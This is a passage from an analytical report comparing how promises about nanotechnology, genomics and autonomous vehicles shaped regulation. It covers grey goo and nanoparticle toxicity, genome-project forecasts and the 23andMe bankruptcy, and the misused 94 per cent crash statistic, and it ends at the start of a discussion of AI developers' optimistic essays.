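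Drexler had proposed such guidance. The committee found that the arguments for it used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems could not be reliably predicted, and favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental evidence. The House had also wanted a date and a full research agenda, which the committee did not provide. Still, the narrow statute did not entirely limit what the experts studied, since they considered the future that Congress had left out of their instructions.

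### The risk that regulators did study

Tiny particles posed a more ordinary danger, for which there was already evidence. The Senate committee's report mentioned grey goo, then turned to "less sensational concerns". NASA researchers had found in preliminary studies that inhaling large amounts of carbon nanotubes was dangerous, and a pathologist in Liverpool had found nanoscale materials to be toxic. The ETC Group, a campaign group, asked whether nanotechnology might become the next asbestos.

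Officials had commercial reasons to listen, since public opposition had already badly damaged the nuclear and genetically modified crop industries. Fisher and Mahajan report that six days after the Act became law, Philip Bond, an under-secretary at the Commerce Department, called dealing with legitimate ethical and social issues "a business proposition". However, the Act authorised only about $25 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or 0.7 per cent of the roughly $3.7 billion total over four years, although other agencies also paid for research on toxicity.

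Concern about particles grew as products reached the market. Van Lente and colleagues summarise a study by Frederick Klaessig, who found that environmental, health and safety questions had gone from a marginal concern in nanotechnology to a central part of its responsible development. Klaessig's example was nanoscale silver, which kills microbes. The EPA conditionally approved a silver product for treating textiles, and in 2013 a federal appeals court overturned part of the approval because the agency had not followed its own rule on risks to small children. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

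Later rules mostly fitted nanomaterials into existing chemicals law. In the European Union, cosmetics makers have had to label nanoscale ingredients since 2013, and companies that register chemicals have had to supply specific data on their nanoscale forms since 2020. In 2024 the EU banned several nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold and platinum. A 2017 EPA rule required American companies to report once on the nanoscale chemicals they made or processed. None of these rules deals with self-replicating machines. Congress never renewed the Act's spending authorisations after 2008, though many of its other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

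### Whether anything was lost

Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, and grey goo remains fiction. Even Drexler played down the danger. In a paper described in The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*, he and Chris Phoenix explained that molecular manufacturing did not need anything like a runaway replicator. Regulators who focused on particles instead of replicators appear to have chosen well.

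This outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding a technology can also help delay it. The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* complains that virtually all the federal money went to other kinds of research. If assemblers were feasible but needed decades of public funding, their absence today would be partly due to their unpopularity in 2003. If they were never feasible, the funding made no difference. A serious feasibility study would have helped tell these possibilities apart.

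The nanotechnology case is better evidence that people who depend on a field will resist a future that might stop it, whether or not they work for a company, than that companies impose their visions on regulators. Drexler's was a vanguard vision, which he promoted from outside the companies and most of the laboratories that did the work. Scientists and research officials had grants and programmes to protect, just as companies had products, and they rejected the alarming half of his vision before the trade association became involved. AI companies, by contrast, publicise some of the gravest warnings about their own technology.

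Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics gives the strongest reason to be glad that officials ignored grey goo. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticises arguments that begin with a speculative "if" and slide into an urgent "then". One example starts from the remote possibility that molecular manufacturing will arrive within 20 to 50 years and concludes that society must prepare now for global abundance. Nordmann objects that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect technologies that are already changing the world. He mentions the toxicity of nanoparticles as a real problem that emerged after some patient waiting.

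A large enough expected loss can still justify preparing for an unlikely future. But Nordmann's argument does not support what Congress did to the feasibility study. He complains that writers on human enhancement skip the "if", and says their first practical step should have been to find out what new capabilities people might actually face. The House's clause would have done this for molecular manufacturing. It would also have cost little. The Congressional Budget Office judged that the costs of the outside advice and studies in the Senate's version "would not be significant".

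## Genomics: promised medicine and the risks that were planned for

Genomics is the study of genomes, the complete sets of DNA that living things carry. Its best-known effort, the Human Genome Project, began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion public project to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. A company, Celera Genomics, later competed with it, and on 26 June 2000 the two teams announced their first drafts together at the White House. Speakers there promised that the work would transform medicine. They also warned of genetic discrimination, and Celera's president asked for new laws against it. Congress passed one in 2008, but it did not cover the 2025 bankruptcy of the consumer testing company 23andMe, whose assets included the genetic data of about 15 million customers.

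### The promises and their dates

President Bill Clinton made the broadest promise. He said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)*, 2000). Craig Venter, Celera's president, saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

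The dates came from Francis Collins, the government scientist who led the public project. Later that morning, in the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), Collins predicted that within 10 years people would be able to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, and that treatment would be completely transformed in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Venter was vaguer in answering the same question. He said nobody could predict which diseases would see breakthroughs first, and that the ones people cared about most might take longer.

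In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) had already imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010 by John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests from a cheek swab. A week later he learns that his lifetime risk of heart disease is 70 per cent, two and a half times the usual figure, and that his risk of lung cancer is six times the usual. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, and John, shocked by the results, quits smoking. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, replied that this was optimistic because there was little investment in the studies needed to supply the data.

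*Fast Forward to 2020* (2000), published in the Department of Energy's newsletter *Human Genome News*, went further. It predicted that there would be at least six times as many drugs by 2020 as the 500 or so then in use, and that gene therapy would be routine and could cure several hundred diseases.

Companies made their boldest claims to investors and possible partners. MIT Technology Review's *When Genes Come True* (1999) reported that William Haseltine, chief executive of Human Genome Sciences, had long said the firm's rapid search for genes would produce a new pharmacopeia. Two years later, he told a visiting government scientist that the company was doing what most of the world would be doing in 10 years. MIT Technology Review's *Consulting Biotech's Oracle* (2001) pointed out that a firm with no products on the market had to sell its vision, and that Haseltine had sold $56 million in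 shares that spring. In the same article, Collins urged scientists not to oversell genomics and spoke of a 50-year timescale.

So companies did not lead in making these promises in the United States, or at least not alone. Public scientists supplied the most specific forecasts, and politicians gave them the largest audience. In *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, Sturdy (2025) read British scientific and policy documents from the 1990s onwards and found that genomics was promised to bring jobs, investment and tax revenue as well as medical benefits. Much of the push to develop genomics inside the National Health Service came from the trade and business departments. Drug companies also had a say in policy and helped to drive the creation of UK Biobank, a national store of genetic and medical data. When the government launched the 100,000 Genomes Project in 2012, it gave the work to a state-owned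 company, Genomics England, which signed a £78 million sequencing contract with the American firm Illumina.

### Late, or wrong?

Sociologists began to study these promises while most of the products were still hypothetical. In *The Drugs Don't Work*, Hedgecoe and Martin (2003) studied pharmacogenetics, which uses genetic differences between patients to improve the design and use of drugs. They compared the field's research agendas, experimental technologies, industry structure and ethical debate, and found two rival visions in all of them. The study is good evidence that expectations were shaping the technology when it had hardly reached the market, though finding two visions counts against the idea that a single corporate vision had taken over.

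In *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin (2004) compared spending on medical research and development with several indicators of output and found that output had not kept pace. Biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, while policymakers assumed a revolution. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007), in an article also called *The myth of the biotech revolution*, extended the assessment to technological, clinical and organisational change and again found that change was gradual. Both studies came early. A drug can spend a decade in trials, so poor results in 2004 did not rule out good ones in 2020.

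Evidence against the promise about common diseases was already emerging. Researchers had expected to find a modest number of genetic variants that strongly affected the risk of conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. They looked for these variants by comparing the genomes of thousands of patients with those of healthy people. Sturdy describes a large British study of this kind from 2007, which covered seven common diseases. It found 24 places in the genome that each had a strong statistical link to one of the diseases, but the effects were too small for clinically useful prediction.

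John's case shows why the size of the effect matters. If a relative risk of 2.5 gives John a 70 per cent chance of heart disease, the ordinary chance is 28 per cent. A variant that raised the risk by a fifth, which is nearer to what such studies usually find, would take it to about 34 per cent, and a doctor would give the same advice at either level.

Evans, Meslin and colleagues (2011) made a similar point about rare conditions in *Deflating the genomic bubble*. An American's lifetime risk of Crohn's disease is about 1 in 1,000, and they questioned how much it helps anyone to learn that their own risk is really 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. They also found little evidence that people change their diet or exercise for long after hearing of a genetic risk. If such news did change behaviour, people told their risk was low might take less care. Their argument is based on other people's studies. They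 blamed the hype on researchers who wanted funding and fame, commercial pressure, journalists, and governments that saw biomedical research mainly as a source of growth.

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) defended the record by reproducing six predictions he had made for 2010 and judging that all had come true, with caveats. But they were easier to fulfil than the story of John. One was that predictive tests would be available for a dozen conditions, which could be true even if the tests predicted little. Another was that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, a ban Collins had publicly supported. He conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care, and said that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term.

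That defence is hard to refute unless it comes with a date. In *A genome story*, Collins hoped for a growing list of benefits over the next one or two decades, "or however long it takes". The 2010 article was more useful because it included a testable forecast that cheaper sequencing would turn up rarer variants with larger effects. Sturdy reports that a British consortium looked for such variants and in 2015 found no evidence of them across a wide range of traits, though it had sequenced only a few thousand people.

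The defence is stronger for treatments. Human Genome Sciences eventually produced belimumab, a lupus drug that blocks a protein the company had discovered. American regulators approved it in 2011. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells. The Energy Department's newsletter had forecast several hundred cures for 2020, but by that year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two gene therapies for inherited diseases. Venter had spoken of about 2,000 American deaths a day from cancer. The American Cancer Society projected about 1,700 a day for 2025, in a larger and older population.

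Diagnosis of rare diseases has been the clearest success, though the speakers in 2000 hardly mentioned it. By 2016 a British study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders had found a genetic diagnosis for around 40 per cent of them. Sturdy notes that most of these families still have no better treatment, and that genomics has improved survival in some cancers but has had a limited effect overall. By 2012 British ministers had largely stopped talking about common diseases and were promising progress on cancer and rare diseases instead. It is therefore fair to call the new drugs late, but that description is too generous for John's 15 tests, since Sturdy finds that most experts still put a low medical value on scores that add up many small genetic risks. Joyner and Paneth (2019) judged the whole 1999 lecture more harshly in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions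 haven't come true*.

### The risks that followed from the promise

The genome project's leaders used public money from the start to study its possible harms, as part of research into its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, the project's first American director, promised in 1988 to fund this research, and in 1993 Congress made its 5 per cent share of the National Institutes of Health's genome budget a legal requirement. Five per cent of the project's entire $3 billion budget would be $150 million. The ELSI programme had four priorities: the use and interpretation of genetic information, its introduction into clinics, the conduct of genetic research, and education.

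Its work reached policymakers. Collins credits much of the Clinton administration's support for a law against genetic discrimination to workshops that the project held with a breast cancer group. An ELSI task force on genetic testing also led the government to set up an advisory panel, amid concern that companies might sell tests before anyone had properly validated them.

But the programme's main worry came from the project's own forecast. Collins wrote that debates about privacy and fair use focused largely on the power of genetic information to predict illness in people who were still healthy. Human Genome News likewise named insurers and employers as those who might obtain a patient's medical information, which both would want for what it predicted. *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, a study of the ethical debate on pharmacogenetics, examines how bioethics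 can strengthen expectations of a technology. Someone who asks what insurers will do with accurate predictions already partly accepts that the predictions will be accurate.

In 1995 Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill against genetic discrimination. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act passed in 2008, by 95 votes to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. It bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to refuse coverage or set premiums. It also bars employers with 15 or more workers from using that information in hiring, firing or promotion. The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

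Legislators knew about these omissions. Life insurers argued that if customers could learn their genetic risks and insurers could not, people who expected to die young would buy large policies, and everybody else's premiums would rise. The argument has some force for a disease such as Huntington's, which a single gene causes and a test predicts almost perfectly, but much less for John's heart disease. In 2020, Florida barred all three kinds of insurer from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set its price.

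Genetic discrimination was probably worth addressing, even though genetic tests turned out to predict common diseases poorly. Tests for single-gene conditions already worked well enough to tempt insurers, and employers could misuse even a poor test. In 2001 the federal employment commission sued the railway company BNSF for secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a supposed genetic cause. The company settled for $2.2 million the next year. Collins also argued that people who feared losing a job or insurance would refuse to join genetic studies. The Act's effect on that fear is harder to establish, because surveys have found that most Americans know little about the law.

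The industry also supported adding discrimination to the agenda rather than keeping it off. At the White House, Venter, the company president, called new laws against it "critical". Companies had an interest in saying so, since customers who fear discrimination do not buy tests.

### 23andMe

23andMe began selling genetic tests to the public in 2007. Customers posted a tube of saliva and received reports on their ancestry and health. Three things later went wrong, and regulators were much better prepared for some than for others.

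The FDA raised the first problem in a warning letter of November 2013. It told 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports because, after years of discussion, the company had still not shown that they were accurate. The agency's main example was a gene linked to breast cancer. A false positive could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false negative could lead her to ignore a real danger. The ELSI task force had worried about this risk in the 1990s. The FDA acted six years after the tests went on sale, but it had the powers it needed. 23andMe withdrew the reports for new customers, and from 2015 the agency authorised some of them, one group at a time.

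The second was a data breach, which the company disclosed in October 2023. Attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 23andMe accounts. Many of the account owners had joined a feature that showed them the profiles of genetic relatives, so the attackers could collect information on about 6.9 million people. Someone then offered lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale online. Customers with unique passwords could still be exposed through a relative's account, and rules about insurers or employers would not have protected them. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company £2.31 million in June 2025.

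By then 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy protection, in March 2025. Investors had valued it at about $6 billion in 2021, but most customers need only one test, and its attempts to develop drugs from its database had not earned enough. Attorneys general advised customers to delete their data, and about 1.9 million asked the company to do so. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but then lost to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which paid $305 million. That price, which covered the rest of the business as well as the data, was about $20 per customer.

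American law gave customers little say in the sale. The federal health privacy rules apply to doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but generally not to a company that sells tests directly to the public. The 2008 Act restricts what insurers and employers may do with genetic information but does not restrict who may buy it from a bankrupt firm. More than two dozen states sued in June 2025, arguing that the company could not sell such data without each customer's express consent. The judge approved the sale later that month. TTAM had promised to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data and set up a privacy advisory board.

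The harm from the sale is so far mostly hypothetical, because the buyer had the same founder and policy as the seller. Another buyer might have had neither, and customers would have had no stronger rights against it.

### Who saw the sale coming

People foresaw, some of them very early, that failing companies might sell their large genomic databases. So although the planners of 2000 prepared for powerful insurers with accurate predictions, it doesn't follow that this risk was forgotten because they imagined genomic medicine would succeed.

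In 2000 an online toy shop called Toysmart went bankrupt and tried to sell its customer records, although it had promised never to share them. The Federal Trade Commission sued. Congress responded in 2005 by amending the bankruptcy law to require courts to appoint an independent ombudsman to examine any proposed sale that would break a company's privacy policy. The same year, the law professor Edward Janger applied the problem to DNA in *Genetic Information, Privacy, and Insolvency*. An actual case followed in 2009, when deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company that also sold tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy. 23andMe told customers in its privacy policy that a bankruptcy might lead to the sale or transfer of their personal information.

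That last warning weakened the 2005 protection, because the amendment was written for companies that break their promises, and 23andMe had reserved the right to sell customers' data. The court appointed the law professor Neil Richards as ombudsman after the states pressed for one, but the sale could go ahead without each customer's consent.

Timing partly explains the gap in the 2008 Act. Its sponsors began work in 1995, when mostly doctors and researchers held genetic data, and 23andMe didn't sell its first test until twelve years later. But consumer testing companies were in business by the time the Act passed, and legislators could have added a clause about them. The omission fits the theory that a picture of successful medicine had fixed attention on insurers and employers. It fits at least as well with the lack of a general privacy law in the United States, where Congress had left customers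 of DNA companies with much the same limited protection as customers of ordinary retailers.

The bankruptcy drew lawmakers' attention to the problem in a way that earlier warnings had not. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would add genetic information to the personal data that bankruptcy law protects and require a company to get customers' consent before selling it.

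## Autonomous vehicles: the safety promise and the risks found on the road

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors and software to do a driver's work. Some need a person ready to take over, while others carry passengers around parts of American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began as a Google project, runs the leading American driverless service. For years, developers and federal officials promoted the technology with the claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, which implies that a computer driver could prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from a government study, but the study's summary warned against reading it that way.

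### From a statistic to a promise

Between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene. Its researchers normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash, often the last failure in the chain of events. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned this reason to a driver in an estimated 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment, such as a slick road, in another 2 per cent. But it also says that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

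Crashes usually have several causes, but this method records only one. If a driver on worn tyres takes a badly lit bend too fast and brakes too late, the researcher records driver error, although better lighting or new tyres might also have prevented the crash. The researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they could miss hidden faults. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the figures to the state legislature in testimony that questioned the value of vehicle inspections.

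NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, soon dropped the caveat. In July 2016 he told a conference on automated vehicles that accounting for all those human errors could "prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes" (NHTSA, *Remarks*, 2016). That September the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, announced a policy on such vehicles and quoted Rosekind as saying that human choice or error caused 94 per cent of crashes. The policy itself, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), used the more careful phrase "can be tied to", but cited the figure, along with the 35,092 deaths on American roads in 2015, to show the need for the technology.

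In 2017, a new administration replaced the policy with the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which called human error the major factor in 94 per cent of fatal crashes. The survey behind that figure had a sample that represented all crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called emergency medical services, not just fatal ones.

Companies used the figure too. Waymo (2017) put it near the front of a public safety report, and Waymo (2018) repeated it in an application to test cars without drivers in California. State officials received a federal statistic, without its caveat, from a company that wanted their permission. But a public agency had produced the number, and the agency's head had turned it into a forecast more than a year before Waymo's report, so Waymo did not invent the promise and press it on the government.

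Streetsblog USA (2020) traced the claim to the original study and pointed out the missing caveat. In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy publicly objected to NHTSA's continued use of the figure. "It's dangerous," said Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates crashes (Transport Topics, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). Safety groups called the statistic an excuse for rising crashes. Blaming drivers for nearly every crash shifts responsibility away from the people who design roads and cars.

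At the time, the figure was on NHTSA's website in a passage about the potential of automated vehicles. The agency removed it within days, according to Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). The department soon adopted a strategy that covers the whole road system, not just drivers' mistakes.

### How many crashes the cars prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes self-driving vehicles would prevent. Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 case files and assumed that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but otherwise took the same risks as people do. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that only about a third of crashes would disappear: the 23 per cent due solely to failures of perception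 and the 10 per cent in which a driver was drunk, ill, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. Decisions such as speeding contributed to about 40 per cent of crashes. To prevent those, developers would have to program cars to prioritise safety over speed and the rider's convenience.

Developers replied that their cars could prevent many more kinds of crash, according to Driving Vision News. Their objection was reasonable, since a company can program a car never to speed. The estimate of a third depends on an assumption about how the cars will drive, so it is not a forecast. The promise based on 94 per cent also depends on such an assumption, but its promoters rarely stated one.

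Six years later the institute had real driving to study. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower than for human drivers.

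This is about twice the improvement in the 2020 estimate. The two figures measure different things, because the 2020 estimate is for a hypothetical world of automated cars, while this one comes from a single fleet driving among human drivers. Still, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than people did, which suggests they drive more cautiously.

Waymo's advantage varied from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers. The comparison left out freeways. About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers in these areas had only about 22 fatal crash involvements per billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about one in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the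 time.

Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of 58. Its other results depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both methods are defensible, and Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate under either.

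The safety promise has held up better than many of the promises about genomic medicine, at least for Waymo. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands. If other fleets could match Waymo's results, delaying their deployment would lead to more deaths. It is hard to establish whether they can, because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage and most publish little or none. In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey, citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted its driving software with misleading and incomplete safety statistics (Markey 2026).

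### What the promise takes for granted

The 94 per cent claim encourages people to picture today's roads with only the driver replaced. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher in science policy at University College London, has argued that much else has to be in place as well. *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (Stilgoe, 2018) is a case study of a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In it, Stilgoe called the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous" misnomers, because people's assumptions about needs, problems and profits shape the technology, and warned that a company's software may learn from a crash while the public learns little. Stilgoe's book *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) started from a later death in Tempe, Arizona, and argued that governments should help to steer the technology instead of waiting for it to arrive. Both works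 interpret a few cases closely, so they are better at exposing assumptions than at showing how common those assumptions are.

Tennant and Stilgoe's 2021 paper, *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, draws on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others in the field. Some developers expected to overcome the messiness of roads with more data. Others planned to master one place at a time, and others wanted simpler surroundings, with clearer markings or fewer unpredictable people. The last approach puts some of the cost on whoever maintains the roads, and pedestrians may have to change how they behave.

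The public and experts disagree about what other road users are entitled to know. Stilgoe's team surveyed about 4,800 people in Britain, and 87 per cent agreed that it must be clear to others that a vehicle is driving itself. In a smaller group of experts, 44 per cent agreed and 28 per cent disagreed. The gap is wide, though the expert sample was too small to measure it precisely. Some developers worry that people will bully or test a car they know to be automated. But a cyclist who tries to make eye contact with a driver has a good reason to want to know that the car is driving itself. Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October 2026 NHTSA proposed cyan lights for vehicles that only a computer can drive.

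Tennant, Stilgoe and colleagues analysed open-ended answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States, and found that worries about safety came up more often than hopes for it. The researchers thought these worries contained useful knowledge about how roads work, although developers often treat them as ignorance that education will correct.

Driverless cars also depend on remote workers, who may provide guidance when a car can't interpret a situation. The 2017 federal guidance mentioned a remote dispatcher only with the proviso "if such an entity exists". Markey (2026) questioned seven companies and found that they all used remote workers, but that the workers' qualifications and the companies' standards for connection delays varied widely. The companies refused to disclose how often the workers stepped in. Markey accepted that remote help may make the cars safer. But a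 fleet's crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the workers, and a regulator who doesn't know how much the workers do can't predict what would happen if a company had fewer of them or if the network failed.

### The risks on the list and the risks on the road

Federal officials had considered many of the dangers that later appeared. The 2016 policy listed 28 "behavioral competencies", or things an automated car should be able to do, from merging at high speed to yielding to an ambulance. Researchers at a California transport programme had supplied the basis for the list.

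| What went wrong | What federal guidance had covered |
|---|---|
| A test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Detecting pedestrians in general; yielding to them "at intersections and crosswalks" |
| A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, 2023 | Moving the car to a safe place after a crash, with no mention of checking underneath it |
| Driverless cars blocked emergency vehicles, 2023 and 2026 | Emergency vehicles, by name, in 2016 and 2017 |
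| Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed, 2026 | Work zones, by name, in 2016 and 2017 |
| Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses | No separate entry in the 2016 list |

The department cut back its remedies more than its list of physical dangers. In 2016 it asked companies to assess their vehicles in 15 areas and planned a rule requiring them to submit the results. The 2017 guidance cut the areas to 12 by dropping privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. Companies no longer had to expect a rule, since the department stressed that it had no mechanism to compel an assessment. The department also said it believed the 12 areas reflected consensus across the industry.

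In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The test driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. An investigator using NHTSA's old method would probably have recorded this crash, too, as human error.

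In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is normally a sensible response to a crash, and the 2017 guidance had suggested it, but a human driver would probably have got out to look.

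Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although staff already knew. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors then stopped funding the taxi service.

Problems with emergency vehicles built up more slowly. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way that year, but state regulators voted that month to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's current head, said such scenes were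 not rare "edge cases". The letter did not name any companies or incidents, according to Carrier Management (2026).

A vision of the future that equated safety with fewer crashes may have made this harm easier to neglect, because someone can die when a car blocks an ambulance without the death adding to any car's crash record. But federal officials had put emergency vehicles on their own list ten years earlier, so ignorance does not explain the delay. They had chosen guidance over binding rules, partly to act faster and, by 2017, also to avoid holding back innovation.

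### Crash reports in America, permits in Britain

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It made the independent study of Waymo possible, and Cruise was penalized for filing an incomplete report under it. But the resulting data has large gaps. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. The database doesn't distinguish between remote workers who advise a car and those who steer it. Carmakers may also know too little to report, since NTSB found that no federal rule requires partly automated cars to record data in a crash. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which removed many trivial incidents. Because the order covers crashes, a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything usually won't be reported.

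Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before it reaches the road, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, which gives regulators a way to examine remote staff. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it. It also restricts marketing that could persuade people that an unauthorised car can drive itself, which directly regulates part of the vision companies promote.

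The Act's safety principles must also aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Teoh and colleagues instead compared Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver and still fall short of the British standard.

British ministers promoted the technology with a similar claim, that human error contributes to 88 per cent of collisions. Much the same promise accompanied a licensing system in one country and voluntary guidance in the other, which suggests that the promise itself does not determine the law. The British system has had far less testing on the road. In June 2025 the government brought forward small passenger pilots to spring 2026, and it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

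American officials are relaxing some rules while writing others. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla launch its Cybercab (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Congress was still evaluating legislation in July, so most of the activity has been in the agencies (Venable, *The On-Ramp*, 2026). In October the Department of Transportation set out a path to wider use of automated vehicles, including trucks (Garner-Bunch, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, 2026).

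NHTSA also plans to write objective tests of how automated cars behave. Morrison told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" to test, the term it used in 2016 for a list of 28 abilities.

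## What developers' essays and policy documents say about the future

The 94 per cent claim about car crashes was easy to trace because it contained a distinctive number. Accounts of AI's future seldom contain one, so researchers compare arguments, slogans and lists of risks, and must judge whether two writers are making the same point.

### Two hopeful essays

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September 2024. In about 1,000 words, he predicted that everyone could one day live better than anyone does now. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long. He imagined AI preventing Alzheimer's disease, doubling the human lifespan and helping liberal democracy prevail permanently.

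Barkett compared the essays closely and found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Barkett considers the overlap significant because the companies compete, differ in their attitudes to risk and have good reasons to sound different.

In the first move, "self-exemption", a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei begins by explaining that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits, partly from distaste for AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then makes predictions about disease and democracy. Barkett argues that this isn't just ordinary hedging, because hedging would have made the later claims more modest. That is a fair test of Amodei's essay, but the evidence from Altman's is thin. It is a sentence conceding that the story "will not be entirely positive", which admits a risk without rejecting the role of prophet.

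Barkett calls the second move "teleological naturalization", which means presenting the result of particular people's choices as the next step in history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" towards the rule of law and democracy, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI could get it there faster. Neither writer discusses whether AI should develop more slowly or whether someone else should lead the work, and readers who accept such a history have less reason to ask.

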